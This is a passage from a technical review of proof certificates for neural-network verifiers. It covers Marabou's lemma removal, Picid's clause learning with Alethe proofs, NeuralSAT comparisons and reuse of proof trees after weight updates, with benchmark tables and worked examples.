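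The 302,021 vectors would take roughly 1.5 gigabytes if stored in dense form. This estimate uses the later version of Marabou, in which an ACAS Xu tableau has about 605 rows: 300 for the neurons' weighted sums, 300 for the extra variables f − b, and 5 for the outputs. At 8 bytes per number, each dense vector takes 4,840 bytes. A sparse format would need less space. Isac and colleagues report the number of vectors but not file sizes.

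### Tracing what each refutation uses

The first way to shrink a certificate is to find the lemmas that no refutation depends on. Whenever Marabou refutes a leaf, the analysis takes that leaf's proof vector w and does the following:

1. Compute the coefficients in w·A.
2. For each variable with a positive coefficient, look up where its upper bound came from. For each variable with a negative coefficient, look up its lower bound.
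3. If the bound came from a lemma, mark that lemma as needed.
4. Repeat the analysis on the marked lemma's own vector, since that may depend on earlier lemmas.

The lemmas are numbered in the order Marabou derived them, and the analysis of each lemma considers only lemmas with lower numbers. This prevents circular arguments and guarantees that the process ends. The analysis visits each lemma at most once, even if many refutations use it.

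Suppose Marabou had learned the lemma f1 ≥ 1 at the root of the toy query from the first section, then split into three leaves and refuted them with the same vectors as before. The leaf with the first neuron inactive uses bounds on x1, x2 and b1. The leaf with both neurons active uses bounds on x1, x2 and b2, and the remaining leaf has a direct conflict on f2. None of them uses the lower bound on f1, so Marabou can delete the lemma.

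A lemma applies only at its own node and below, so Marabou can delete any lemma that is still unmarked when it closes that subtree. This saves memory during the search and space in the certificate. Isac and colleagues' later verifier, Picid, writes out a lemma's proof only after the analysis has marked the lemma as needed, and uses the same analysis to derive clauses that guide the search.

Removing unused lemmas does not change the tree, because every leaf still needs its own refutation. Users do not have to trust the analysis that finds these lemmas. If a bug deleted a lemma that a leaf needs, the checker would reject that leaf.

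### Using up the slack

Some of the marked lemmas are still unnecessary. A leaf passes if the largest possible value of its weighted sum is negative. If that value is −1, the refutation has a slack of 1, so it would still work with somewhat looser bounds.

Isac and colleagues measure how much of the slack each lemma accounts for. If variable x_j has a positive coefficient c_j and a lemma lowered its upper bound from u_input to u, deleting the lemma raises the sum by at most

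c_j·(u_input − u).

This amount is the lemma's contribution, and lower bounds work the same way. The estimate is conservative because it reverts to the original query's bound, even though a split or an earlier lemma may still provide a tighter one.

A lemma's own vector also has slack if it proves a tighter bound than the lemma requires. In the single-leaf proof of the toy query, for example, the first lemma gives f1 ≥ 1, and the second lemma's vector uses this to prove b2 ≤ −2. The second lemma requires only b2 ≤ 0 to conclude that f2 ≤ 0, so if the certificate records that weaker bound, the vector has a slack of 2. Removing the first lemma returns the lower bound on f1 to 0, which weakens the bound on b2 by 2·(1 − 0) = 2, exactly the available slack. The certificate can therefore omit the first lemma and needs one proof vector instead of two.

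An exact fit is acceptable for a lemma but not for a leaf, because a sum whose largest value is 0 is not a contradiction. The published pseudocode allows exact fits in both cases. They should be rare in practice, and the checker would reject any leaf with one.

When a vector depends on several lemmas, the simplest rule is to drop those with the smallest contributions first and stop when the next one would exceed the remaining slack. This removes as many dependencies as possible for a given vector, but it does not always give the smallest certificate. In the paper's example, a vector has a slack of 1 and depends on lemma A, which contributes 0.5, and lemma B, which contributes 0.6. Their total of 1.1 exceeds the slack, so only one can be dropped. The rule drops A and keeps B, but if another refutation already depends on A, the certificate ends up with both lemmas.

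Isac and colleagues avoid this by not using slack on lemmas that the certificate must keep anyway. In the example, A stays because the other refutation needs it. Removing B from the vector reduces the slack by 0.6 and leaves the certificate with one fewer lemma.

The alternative rule first drops the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas. Suppose lemma A depends on no others, lemma B depends on 20 earlier ones, and nothing else needs A or B. Dropping A would leave B and its 20 dependencies in the certificate, while dropping B would leave only A. The rule can also give a worse result. If one lemma with many dependencies contributes 0.9 and three others contribute 0.3 each, dropping the first uses up the slack that could have removed the other three. The rule also takes more computation because it traces each candidate's dependencies before dropping any.

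Both rules leave the proof vectors unchanged. A leaf usually has many valid vectors, and a different one might need fewer lemmas. Isac and colleagues list the search for such vectors as future work. Both rules also reduce the margin by which a refutation succeeds, from 1 to 0.4 in the example with A and B. A smaller margin leaves less room for rounding errors, although the experiments show no sign of more rejected certificates. The one ACAS Xu query that sometimes failed certification had also caused trouble in the original tests.

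### Results on six benchmarks

Isac and colleagues added these methods to Marabou and tested them on six benchmarks:

- **ACAS Xu**: 180 queries on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each.
- **cersyve**: 12 queries on networks with 65 to 198 ReLUs that certify the safety of control systems.
- **CORA**: 189 robustness queries on an image classifier with seven layers of 250 ReLUs.
- **MaxLeaky**: 177 robustness queries on a wine classifier. Besides 64 ReLUs, it has 32 leaky ReLUs, which scale down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and 16 maxpool neurons, which output the largest of several values.
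- **Robotics**: 2,340 queries on navigation controllers with 32 ReLUs.
- **SafeNLP**: 1,080 queries on language-processing networks with 128 ReLUs.

Each run used a single processor. ACAS Xu and CORA had limits of 5 hours and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the others had 2.5 hours and 2 gigabytes. The table gives averages over the queries that every version solved. "Tracing" means dependency analysis alone, and "tracing and slack" adds the rule that drops the smallest contributions first. The last three columns compare the original Marabou with the "tracing and slack" version.

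| Benchmark | Vectors, original | Vectors, tracing | Vectors, tracing and slack | Checking, original | Checking, tracing and slack | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| cersyve | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
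| Robotics | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

Only lemmas can be removed, so the ACAS Xu figures show that at least 82% of the original vectors were lemmas that Marabou did not need. This result does not rely on the 2022 leaf counts, and it fits the earlier finding by Desmartin and colleagues that lemmas took up about 80% of checking time on a few ACAS Xu queries.

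Tracing alone accounts for most of the reduction on every benchmark. Its largest reduction is about a factor of five, although the paper's conclusion describes its effect as an order of magnitude. Dropping the lemmas with the most dependencies gave almost the same sizes as dropping those with the smallest contributions, except on CORA, where it left 11,550 vectors instead of 8,820. Dropping by dependencies slowed verification by 10% on CORA and 20.2% on cersyve, compared with 23.9% and 6.9% for dropping by contribution.

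Whether the analysis saves time overall depends on the mix of queries, because Marabou also runs it on SAT queries, which need no certificate. On CORA, all 104 queries in the comparison were UNSAT. Verification took about 305 seconds longer per query and checking took about 1,367 seconds less, for a net saving of almost 18 minutes per query. On ACAS Xu, which had 82 UNSAT and 39 SAT queries in the comparison, the net saving was about 22 minutes for the whole set. On cersyve and Robotics, the added verification time slightly exceeded the reduction in checking time if each certificate is checked only once.

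The averages leave out the queries that the original Marabou could not finish, which probably had the largest certificates. On ACAS Xu, 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory:

| Version of Marabou | SAT | UNSAT | Timeouts | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Tracing | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| Tracing and slack, smallest contributions first | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
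| Tracing and slack, most dependencies first | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

Tracing removed every memory failure and added 25 UNSAT verdicts and 3 SAT verdicts. The other 29 queries that had run out of memory reached the time limit instead. The two rules that use slack produce smaller certificates on average, but the verifier ran out of memory more often with them than with tracing alone. Isac and colleagues do not explain this. The average size of a finished certificate may be a poor guide to the verifier's peak memory use.

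SafeNLP showed a similar but smaller improvement. With tracing and the smallest contributions first, memory failures fell from 272 to 208, and UNSAT verdicts rose from 196 to 219. On CORA, the original version had no memory failures but timed out on 81 queries. The same method reduced timeouts to 67 and raised UNSAT verdicts from 107 to 122, which Isac and colleagues attribute mainly to faster checking.

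MaxLeaky was the only benchmark where the versions with lemma removal returned fewer UNSAT verdicts than the original Marabou, 160 to 162 compared with 163. A version that had the new data structures but removed no lemmas also returned 160. This suggests that the loss came from the extra information stored with each lemma, which took up part of the 2 gigabytes of memory. On the other benchmarks, removing lemmas freed more than enough memory to compensate, but on MaxLeaky tracing removed less than a quarter of the vectors. The difference is only one to three queries, so it may not mean much.

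### Checking time per vector

The CORA certificates had about a sixth as many vectors as the ACAS Xu certificates but took 25 times as long to check. Dividing the average checking time by the average number of vectors gives the time per vector. The middle column below is for the version with new data structures but no lemma removal, and all times are in milliseconds.

| Benchmark | Original | New data structures only | Tracing and slack |
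|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cersyve | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| CORA | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| MaxLeaky | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Robotics | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| SafeNLP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.095 |

A vector from CORA took about 150 times as long to check as one from ACAS Xu. Much of this difference comes from network size, because checking a dense vector takes one multiplication for every entry in the tableau. The CORA network has 1,750 ReLUs, 784 input pixels and 10 outputs, so its tableau has about 3,510 rows and 6,044 columns. An ACAS Xu tableau has about 605 rows and 910 columns. If preprocessing removes nothing, the CORA tableau has about 39 times as many entries.

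That leaves a factor of about four unexplained. The CORA vectors may have had a larger share of nonzero entries, so the checker could skip less of the work. The larger tableau may also have been too big for the processor's fast memory, since it would take about 170 megabytes if stored densely, compared with 4.4 for ACAS Xu. The paper does not report the data needed to separate these effects.

Storage size is no better a guide. A dense CORA vector takes about 28 kilobytes, so 49,202 of them take roughly 1.4 gigabytes, nearly the same as the average ACAS Xu certificate.

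Checking time did not fall in exact proportion to the number of vectors. Isac and colleagues suggest that the lemmas their method keeps have sparser vectors, which are quicker to check. If so, removing lemmas should reduce the time per vector. On cersyve it fell by almost 40%, which supports this. On ACAS Xu it fell by about a third, but nearly all of that drop came from the new data structures, before any lemmas were removed. It fell only slightly on CORA and rose slightly on MaxLeaky.

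These comparisons are also sensitive to noise and implementation details. The new data structures left the number of vectors unchanged, but checking became 30% faster on ACAS Xu and 32% slower on SafeNLP. Counting the nonzero entries before and after lemma removal would be a more direct test.

### Proving the property on a smaller network

In the earlier formula for certificate size, (L + K)·m, removing lemmas reduces only K, the number of lemmas. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a way to reduce m, the number of rows in the tableau, by proving the property on a smaller network. The certificate then has two parts:

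- a proof that the property holds for the smaller network;
- a proof that if the property holds for the smaller network, it also holds for the original.

Marabou can already produce the first part. For the second, Elboher and colleagues use the network-shrinking method from CORA, one of the verifiers in VNN-COMP. CORA finds neurons in the same layer that have similar bounds over the permitted inputs, removes them, and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval.

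In the paper's example, five hidden neurons feed one output. For the permitted inputs, two are always 0 and a third stays between 0.09 and 0.11. These three neurons have output weights of 1, 1 and −5, so together they add between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. The smaller network keeps the other two neurons and adds an unknown amount p in that range to the output. Every output of the original network is also possible in the smaller one, so if none of the smaller network's possible outputs violates the property, none of the original's does.

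Marabou can treat p as an extra input with its own bounds. (The paper's encoding of this example gives p the range −0.05 to 0.45, which appears to be a mistake.) If all five hidden neurons are ReLUs, the tableau shrinks from 11 rows to 5, and each proof vector is less than half as long.

The proof for the second part follows the network layer by layer. The checker confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones and that each interval covers the effect of the neurons that CORA removed. It does not have to choose which neurons to merge. These checks should take much less time than checking a large proof tree, because they need only simple arithmetic on the network's weights and bounds.

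The search for a suitable network works as follows:

1. Build a small network and verify the property on it, without producing a proof.
2. If the verifier finds a violating input that also violates the property on the original network, return SAT.
3. If the verdict is UNSAT, try to produce both parts of the certificate, and return them if this succeeds.
4. Otherwise, build a larger and more precise network and try again.

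The first verification can use any verifier, including a fast one that produces no proofs. Marabou then has to verify the same small network again to produce the certificate.

A smaller network does not guarantee a smaller certificate. The merged neurons in the original network vary with the inputs, and therefore with the other neurons, but p in the smaller network can take any value in its range regardless of the inputs. This freedom can create false violations, which force the method to use a larger network. It can also make leaves harder to refute, so that Marabou needs more splits and the certificate contains more vectors, although each vector would be shorter.

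Elboher and colleagues describe the proposal as work in progress and have not yet implemented it or measured certificate size, verification time or checking time. They expect smaller certificates because the networks have fewer neurons and are faster to verify. Lemma removal should also work on the first part of the certificate, since Marabou produces that part in the usual way, but they have not tested this combination.

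## Learning from refuted branches and combining proofs from parallel workers

Unlike removing unused lemmas, conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, can reduce the number of leaves that a verifier has to refute. When the verifier refutes a branch, it identifies which phase decisions the refutation used and records that combination as a conflict clause, which excludes it from the rest of the search.

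### How one refutation closes other branches

Suppose a network has four unstable neurons, A, B, C and D, and the verifier splits them in that order on every branch. If no branch closes until all four have a fixed phase, the tree has 16 leaves.

The verifier starts with the leaf on which all four are active. Its proof vector uses the bounds from the splits on B and D, but not those from A and C. B and D therefore cannot both be active, whatever the phases of A and C. Written as a clause, this is

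B inactive or D inactive.

On the next leaf, D is inactive and the other three are active. If the refutation again uses only B and D, the verifier learns

B inactive or D active.

D must be either active or inactive, so together the two clauses imply that B is inactive. This way of combining clauses is called resolution. Eight of the 16 leaves have B active, and the verifier has excluded them all by refuting just two of them. The eight leaves with B inactive still need their own refutations, which makes 10 in total.

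A tree that split B first and D second would also have had 10 leaves, but the verifier could not have determined this at the start. Clause learning avoids some of the extra work caused by splitting on the wrong neurons.

Short clauses are the most useful because a clause that names k of a network's n unstable neurons excludes 2^(n−k) phase combinations. A clause that names every decision on the path excludes only the branch just refuted, which the verifier would never have revisited. According to Isac and colleagues, earlier verifiers either learned clauses naively or reran their solvers to shorten the clauses.

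### Getting the clause from the proof vector

Picid, the verifier that Isac and colleagues built on top of Marabou, avoids the extra solving because Marabou's proof vector w already shows what a refutation used. Picid traces each bound to its source with a variant of their method for removing lemmas. If a bound came from a phase decision, Picid adds the opposite phase to the clause, whether the refutation uses the bound directly or through a lemma. Removing an unneeded lemma can therefore shorten both the proof and the clause, because decisions that only that lemma depended on no longer contribute to the clause.

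The Picid paper's example has three inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

b1 = i1 − i2, b2 = 2·i2 + i3, o = f2 − f1.

The query is whether o can be −2 or less. As in later versions of Marabou, each ReLU has an extra variable a = f − b, which is 0 when the neuron is active. On the branch with the first neuron active, the proof vector combines the equations into

i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0.

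The left-hand side is at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the branch has no solution. Five of the six bounds used in the refutation come from the query, and the sixth, a1 ≤ 0, comes from the decision to make the first neuron active. The learned clause is therefore "first neuron inactive". Marabou had also derived a lemma that the second neuron is always active, but neither leaf uses it, so Picid leaves it out of the proof.

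### Two solvers, one search

Picid divides the search between CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that keeps track of phases and clauses, and Marabou, which handles the linear constraints. They work as follows:

1. Marabou preprocesses the query, and Picid creates a true-or-false variable for the phase of each ReLU.
2. CaDiCaL requests a neuron to split. Picid scores the candidates with a mixture of Marabou's branching rule and VSIDS, a SAT-solver rule that favours variables from recent conflicts.
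3. Marabou applies the chosen phase, tightens the bounds and reports any other phases that follow. If CaDiCaL needs a reason for one of these, Picid derives a clause from the lemma that fixed it.
4. If the constraints have no solution, Picid turns the proof vector into a conflict clause and passes it to CaDiCaL.
5. CaDiCaL combines the clause with earlier ones, undoes some of its decisions and sets any phases that the clauses now imply.

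The search ends when Marabou finds a violating input or CaDiCaL derives the empty clause, which no choice of phases can satisfy.

SMT solvers have long combined clause learning with arithmetic, but cvc5 did not solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours in the team's preliminary tests. One difference is that Picid uses true-or-false variables only for the phases and leaves the remaining constraints to Marabou.

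### How an Alethe proof joins the two kinds of step

Picid's proofs must cover both CaDiCaL's logic and Marabou's arithmetic. Alethe, the SMT proof format that Picid uses, can express both. An Alethe proof begins with assumptions, which are the equations, bounds and ReLUs of the query. Each later step applies a named rule, lists any earlier steps it relies on, and states the resulting clause. The last step derives the empty clause.

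Alethe's version of Farkas' lemma requires a multiplier for every constraint in the refutation. Marabou's vector has multipliers only for the equations, so Picid calculates the multipliers for the bounds from the coefficients in w·A. It does this in arbitrary-precision arithmetic, unlike the rest of Marabou's calculations, and omits any multipliers that are zero.

In the example, the refutation has five equations and six bounds, so the step lists 11 multipliers. It shows that at least one of those 11 constraints is false. Resolution removes the ten that are assumptions of the query, leaving the conclusion that a1 ≤ 0 is false. Since a1 ≤ 0 follows whenever the first neuron is active, another resolution step gives "first neuron inactive". The other leaf gives "first neuron active" in the same way, and resolving the two produces the empty clause.

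On larger queries, CaDiCaL also logs how it combines clauses, and Picid translates this log into further resolution steps. The checker does not need a separate test for missing branches, because no valid sequence of resolution steps could reach the empty clause if the refutations left a case open.

Proofs in this format are long. The full proof for the two-neuron example has 18 assumptions and 17 steps, including those for the unused lemma, which a real file would omit. Exact arithmetic and a general-purpose checker also take time. Carcara, the checker for Alethe, averaged 395 seconds on Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs, while Marabou's own C++ checker took 66 seconds in the earlier lemma-removal experiments. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from separate experiments.

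In return, users get a general-purpose checker written by a different team. For stronger guarantees, they can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover with a small trusted core.

Some steps have no proof. Marabou tests its vector before it goes into the file. If the test fails, Picid writes the clause with a rule called "hole", which marks it as unproven and leaves it to an external solver that is less sensitive to rounding. Carcara reports a proof as "holey" if it contains such steps and all the others are correct. A holey proof does not establish the verdict until the clauses marked as holes are proved.

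Marabou's preprocessing remains outside the proof. If preprocessing alone settles a query, Picid produces no proof at all.

### Proofs from several workers

Marabou can use several processors through its split-and-conquer method, but not while producing its own proofs, according to *Marabou Tutorial* (2026). Picid removes this restriction. It divides the query into subqueries by fixing the phases of a few neurons, then puts the subqueries in a queue. Each worker repeatedly takes one and solves it with its own copies of CaDiCaL and Marabou.

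All the workers write to the same proof file. They do no further preprocessing, so a given variable stands for the same neuron's phase in every part of the proof. Once they have all finished, one worker adds the concluding steps. For example, with subqueries for the four phase combinations of neurons A and C, the four parts of the proof would each rule out one combination. Resolution would then derive the empty clause from these four results.

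The workers do not share the clauses they learn, which can cancel the benefit of clause learning. In the example with 16 leaves, one verifier needed two refutations to show that B is always inactive. With four subqueries for A and C, each worker needs two refutations of its own to show this, or eight in total. The other eight leaves bring the total back to 16, the same as without clause learning.

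### Measured verification and checking times

Isac and colleagues tested Picid on one core and on 16. They compared it with a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs but does not learn clauses. Memory was limited to 32 gigabytes for verification and 64 for checking. Carcara always ran on a single thread. The time limit for verification was 90 minutes per query on ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC, a set of digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons, and 30 minutes on cersyve and SafeNLP.

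The table gives average times in seconds for the UNSAT queries that every method solved.

| Benchmark | Marabou, verifying | Marabou, checking | Picid (1 core), verifying | Picid (1 core), checking | Picid (16 cores), verifying | Picid (16 cores), checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 522 | 395 | 226 | 114 | 128 | 288 |
| cersyve | 174 | 103 | 64 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| SafeNLP | 94 | 62 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
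| MNIST_FC | 343 | 8.4 | 75 | 2.9 | 50 | 7.9 |

On one core, Picid verified these queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou, partly because Marabou spent time writing longer Alethe files. When Marabou used its native proof format, Picid was 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast, which is a fairer estimate of what the new search contributes. On MNIST_FC, however, Picid found 25 violations on one core and Marabou found 36.

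Picid's proofs were about three to six times as fast to check as Marabou's. Picid both learns clauses and leaves out unneeded lemmas, so clause learning may not account for all of the speedup. In the earlier experiments, removing lemmas alone made checking five to nine times as fast on ACAS Xu, cersyve and SafeNLP. If the Marabou baseline kept all its lemmas, removing the unneeded ones could explain the whole speedup. Testing a version of Picid with lemma removal but no clause learning would show how much each contributes.

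Using 16 cores made verification only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as using one. Marabou could also solve all of these queries, so the gain may be larger on harder ones. Checking took longer on three of the four benchmarks. The total time for verifying and checking rose from about 340 seconds to 416 on ACAS Xu but fell on the other three benchmarks.

Isac and colleagues suspect that checking takes longer because the workers produce independent proof fragments. They plan to let workers share clauses and the proofs behind them. The example with 16 leaves shows how independent fragments could lead to duplication.

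### How many verdicts ended with a valid proof

| Benchmark | Cores | UNSAT verdicts | Valid proof | Proof with holes | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 16 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| cersyve | 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | 16 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 1 | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
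| SafeNLP | 16 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC | 1 | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| MNIST_FC | 16 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that Picid generated valid proofs in more than 99% of cases. That figure matches the table if it excludes verdicts with no proof and checks that did not finish. With those excluded, 500 of 504 proofs were valid on one core. Of all UNSAT verdicts, about 90% ended with a valid proof on one core (500 of 558) and 88% on 16 cores (527 of 598).

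On ACAS Xu, the extra cores produced 15 more UNSAT verdicts but only four more valid proofs, because Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of the larger proofs. The MNIST_FC counts are for individual queries. Picid cannot yet handle a property with several alternative violations, so the team divided each property into nine queries. A classifier is robust around an image only if all nine are UNSAT.

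Nearly all the faulty proofs came from cersyve, whose queries are numerically unstable. On two of these queries, only Picid returned UNSAT, and Carcara rejected both proofs. On another, Picid returned UNSAT but Marabou found a violation, so Picid's verdict was wrong. Carcara confirmed everything in that proof except its holes, which are clauses left unproven. Unless preprocessing introduced the error, at least one of those clauses must be false.

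In an ordinary proof tree, a wrongly refuted leaf hides only violations at that leaf. A false clause can do more damage because it also closes every other branch that contains the same combination of phases, and CaDiCaL may use it to derive more false clauses. The holes show where the error could have started, but not which parts of the search it affected.

### NeuralSAT on the same queries

The team also ran NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu, the only benchmark for which they managed to generate NeuralSAT proofs. NeuralSAT verified much faster, returning 135 UNSAT verdicts in an average of 76 seconds, while Picid on one core returned 95 in an average of 631 seconds. Isac and colleagues attribute the gap to fast bounding methods whose results are hard to prove in detail.

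Picid moved ahead of NeuralSAT when only certified verdicts were counted. Carcara confirmed 94 of Picid's verdicts. APTPchecker confirmed 58 of NeuralSAT's 135 and ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 had no proof. On the queries that every method solved, APTPchecker took an average of 731 seconds and Carcara took 114.

In Duong and colleagues' own comparison, APTPchecker was about as fast as Marabou's checker on typical problems and much faster on the slowest. The choice of networks may explain the difference. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, so each proof vector is short and quick to check. But its proof trees can have thousands of leaves, and each leaf may require a call to Gurobi. Duong and colleagues used networks with up to 3,920 neurons and much smaller trees. The two certificate designs probably suit different queries, although differences between the verifiers'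 trees could also have affected the result.

### Clauses and independent leaves

A learned clause shortens a proof because later parts can rely on it, but those parts are then no longer independent. In the example with 16 leaves, the proof omits the refutations of six leaves because of the learned clause that B is always inactive. If the checker rejects either of the two refutations used to derive that clause, the proof no longer covers any of those six leaves.

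The Alethe format seems to allow parallel checking, although Isac and colleagues did not test it. Each step lists its conclusion and premises, so one processor could check a step while another checks its premises. The Farkas steps need no premises, so a checker could distribute them across processors as freely as the leaves of an APTP certificate. The resolution steps need a shared list of clauses, but each one takes little computation.

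APTP has no place for clauses. A verifier that learns them, as NeuralSAT does, still has to list enough leaves to cover every phase combination. In the example, the part of the tree with B active could take four lines:

- A, B, C and D active;
- A, B and C active, D inactive;
- A and B active, C inactive;
- A inactive, B active.

The last two lines are the branches that the learned clause closed before the verifier split D. The checker does not have the clause, so it has to refute these branches from scratch and may need to try both phases of D in each. Clause learning can therefore shift work from the verifier to the checker.

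Clauses can also carry over from one query to another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) adds this to Marabou for tasks such as finding the largest radius within which a network is robust. When the new query refines the old one, such as by checking the same property on a smaller box of inputs, an impossible combination of phases stays impossible and its proof vector stays valid, as it does after a split. A certificate for the new query could copy the old vectors, but it would need to include those for every inherited clause that the proof uses.

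## Fast verification during development and certificates at release

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Retraining a network, compressing it or repairing a fault changes the weights, and the old certificate does not by itself prove anything about the new version. Certifying every version could waste a lot of computation, since users only need a certificate for the version they receive.

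Duong and colleagues suggest that developers use the fastest verification strategy while the network is changing and, once every property holds, switch to one whose proofs are easier to check. They make this suggestion in a single sentence about future work and have not tested it.

### What the two stages could save

Suppose a team makes 50 revisions of a network, and each revision must satisfy 200 properties. Suppose also that a fast run takes 10 seconds per property, while a run with the more checkable strategy takes 40 seconds, including the check.

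| Plan | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Certify every revision | 50 × 200 × 40 s | 400,000 s (111 hours) |
| Use fast runs throughout and certify only the last revision | 50 × 200 × 10 s + 200 × 40 s | 108,000 s (30 hours) |

Suppose a fast run takes f seconds, a checkable run takes c seconds, and the network goes through R revisions. Using a checkable run for every revision takes R·c seconds per property, while using a fast run for every revision and one checkable run at release takes R·f + c. The two-stage plan is faster when R is greater than c/(c − f), which is 1.33 here, so it saves time from the second revision onwards. Its speedup can never exceed c/f, which is four in this example.

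The ratio c/f depends on the certificate design. In the first tests of Marabou's certificates, producing the proof vectors added only 5.7% to the running time. A team using Marabou would therefore save time mainly by skipping the checks or by using a faster verifier during development.

With APTP, a verifier only has to write out the phases it has already recorded, so the team could keep the certificates from the last fast run and try to check those first. Duong and colleagues measured success rates of 93.7% to 99.4% for their checker. At those rates, 1 to 13 of the 200 properties would need another run with a different strategy, such as splitting further to make the leaves easier to check.

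### What could go wrong at release

The checkable strategy may time out on properties that the fast one verified. On the ACAS Xu queries from the previous section, Picid on one core failed to confirm at least 40 of NeuralSAT's 135 UNSAT verdicts, and APTPchecker confirmed only 58 of the 135. A team could allow more time or retrain the network to make it easier to verify, but retraining would mean verifying every property again.

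A wrong UNSAT verdict could also go unnoticed until release. If the fast verifier misses a violation at revision 5, the team may build 45 more revisions on a faulty network. Repairing it changes the weights, so all 200 properties need new fast runs and new certificates. In the example, this takes 10,000 seconds of computation, but the team could lose far more time in wasted development work.

Certifying a sample of properties at each revision would reduce both risks. Certifying ten properties at each of the first 49 revisions would add 19,600 seconds, bringing the total to 127,600 seconds, less than a third of the time needed to certify every property at every revision. If the verdict on one property is wrong at every revision, a random sample of ten has a 5% chance of including it each time, and the chance of including it at least once in 49 revisions is 92%. Certifying the properties in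 rotation would reach it within 20 revisions.

Trying the checkable strategy on a random sample of properties would reveal frequent timeouts sooner. If the strategy fails on 20 of the 200 properties, a random sample of ten has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. The team would still have to certify all 200 properties at release, because certificates for the sample don't prove the other properties.

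### Checking an old tree against new weights

Certification would take less computation if parts of an old certificate could be reused after the weights changed. Most research on reuse aims instead to help the verifier finish sooner, and users still have to trust its verdict. For reused material to serve in a certificate, a separate checker must be able to test it against the new weights.

An APTP tree meets this condition because it stores phases and no weights. Developers could give the checker the old tree and the new network's file. The format allows this, though Duong and colleagues do not propose it. The tree's completeness depends only on its splits, so every input to the new network still belongs to at least one leaf. If the checker refutes every leaf with the new weights, the property holds and the verifier does not have to run.

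This argument relies on the fact that, for any tree of splits on a given architecture, proving the property at every leaf is equivalent to proving it for the whole network. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues prove this in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023).

Suppose retraining changes the toy network from the first section to

b1 = x1 − 1.1·x2, b2 = −1.9·f1.

The old three-leaf tree still works. The first neuron cannot be inactive, because b1 is at least 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. If the second neuron is inactive, y is 0. Both neurons cannot be active, because b2 would be at most −1.9 × 0.9 = −1.71, and an active neuron needs b2 ≥ 0.

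This method can fail in three ways:

- The new network has different neurons, so the phases in the file no longer refer to the right ones.
- The property no longer holds. At least one leaf then has a solution, which gives the developers a real violating input, rounding errors aside.
- The property holds, but the old splits suit the new weights badly. The leaves may then take too long to solve.

The checker also has to recompute its bounds and repeat stabilisation, since both depend on the weights. Gurobi can start from the solution to an earlier, similar problem, but Ugare and colleagues found that this did not significantly speed up their verifier. An earlier solution is unlikely to help at a leaf that has no solution.

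### How well old trees suit updated networks

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, uses an old tree to speed up verification of an updated network:

1. It verifies the original network and saves the tree, with the bound it obtained at each node.
2. It removes splits that barely improved the bound. Where it removes a split, it keeps the subtree below one child and discards the other.
3. It starts verifying the new network at the leaves of this smaller tree and splits any leaf that it cannot close.
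4. When it needs new splits, it favours neurons whose splits worked well on the original network.

The smaller tree is still complete because the splits in the subtree that IVAN keeps now apply to the whole parent problem. In the paper's worked example, verifying the new network takes 9 bound calculations from scratch, 5 when starting from the old tree and 3 when starting from the smaller one.

The team tested IVAN on five image classifiers after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The table shows the speedup over verification from scratch. "Old tree" means IVAN reused the tree without removing splits or changing how it chose new ones.

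| Network | 16-bit, old tree | 16-bit, full IVAN | 8-bit, old tree | 8-bit, full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51× | 4.43× | 1.07× | 2.02× |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.62× | 3.09× | 1.27× | 1.71× |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.02× | 2.52× | 1.08× | 1.78× |
| Photographs, wide convolutional | 1.43× | 1.87× | 0.75× | 1.53× |
| Photographs, deep convolutional | 1.64× | 3.21× | 1.15× | 1.25× |

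The unmodified tree helped little after 8-bit quantisation, which changes the weights more. In a separate test with random changes of 2% to every weight, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast as starting again, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. An old tree is therefore more likely to help with late, small adjustments than with early retraining.

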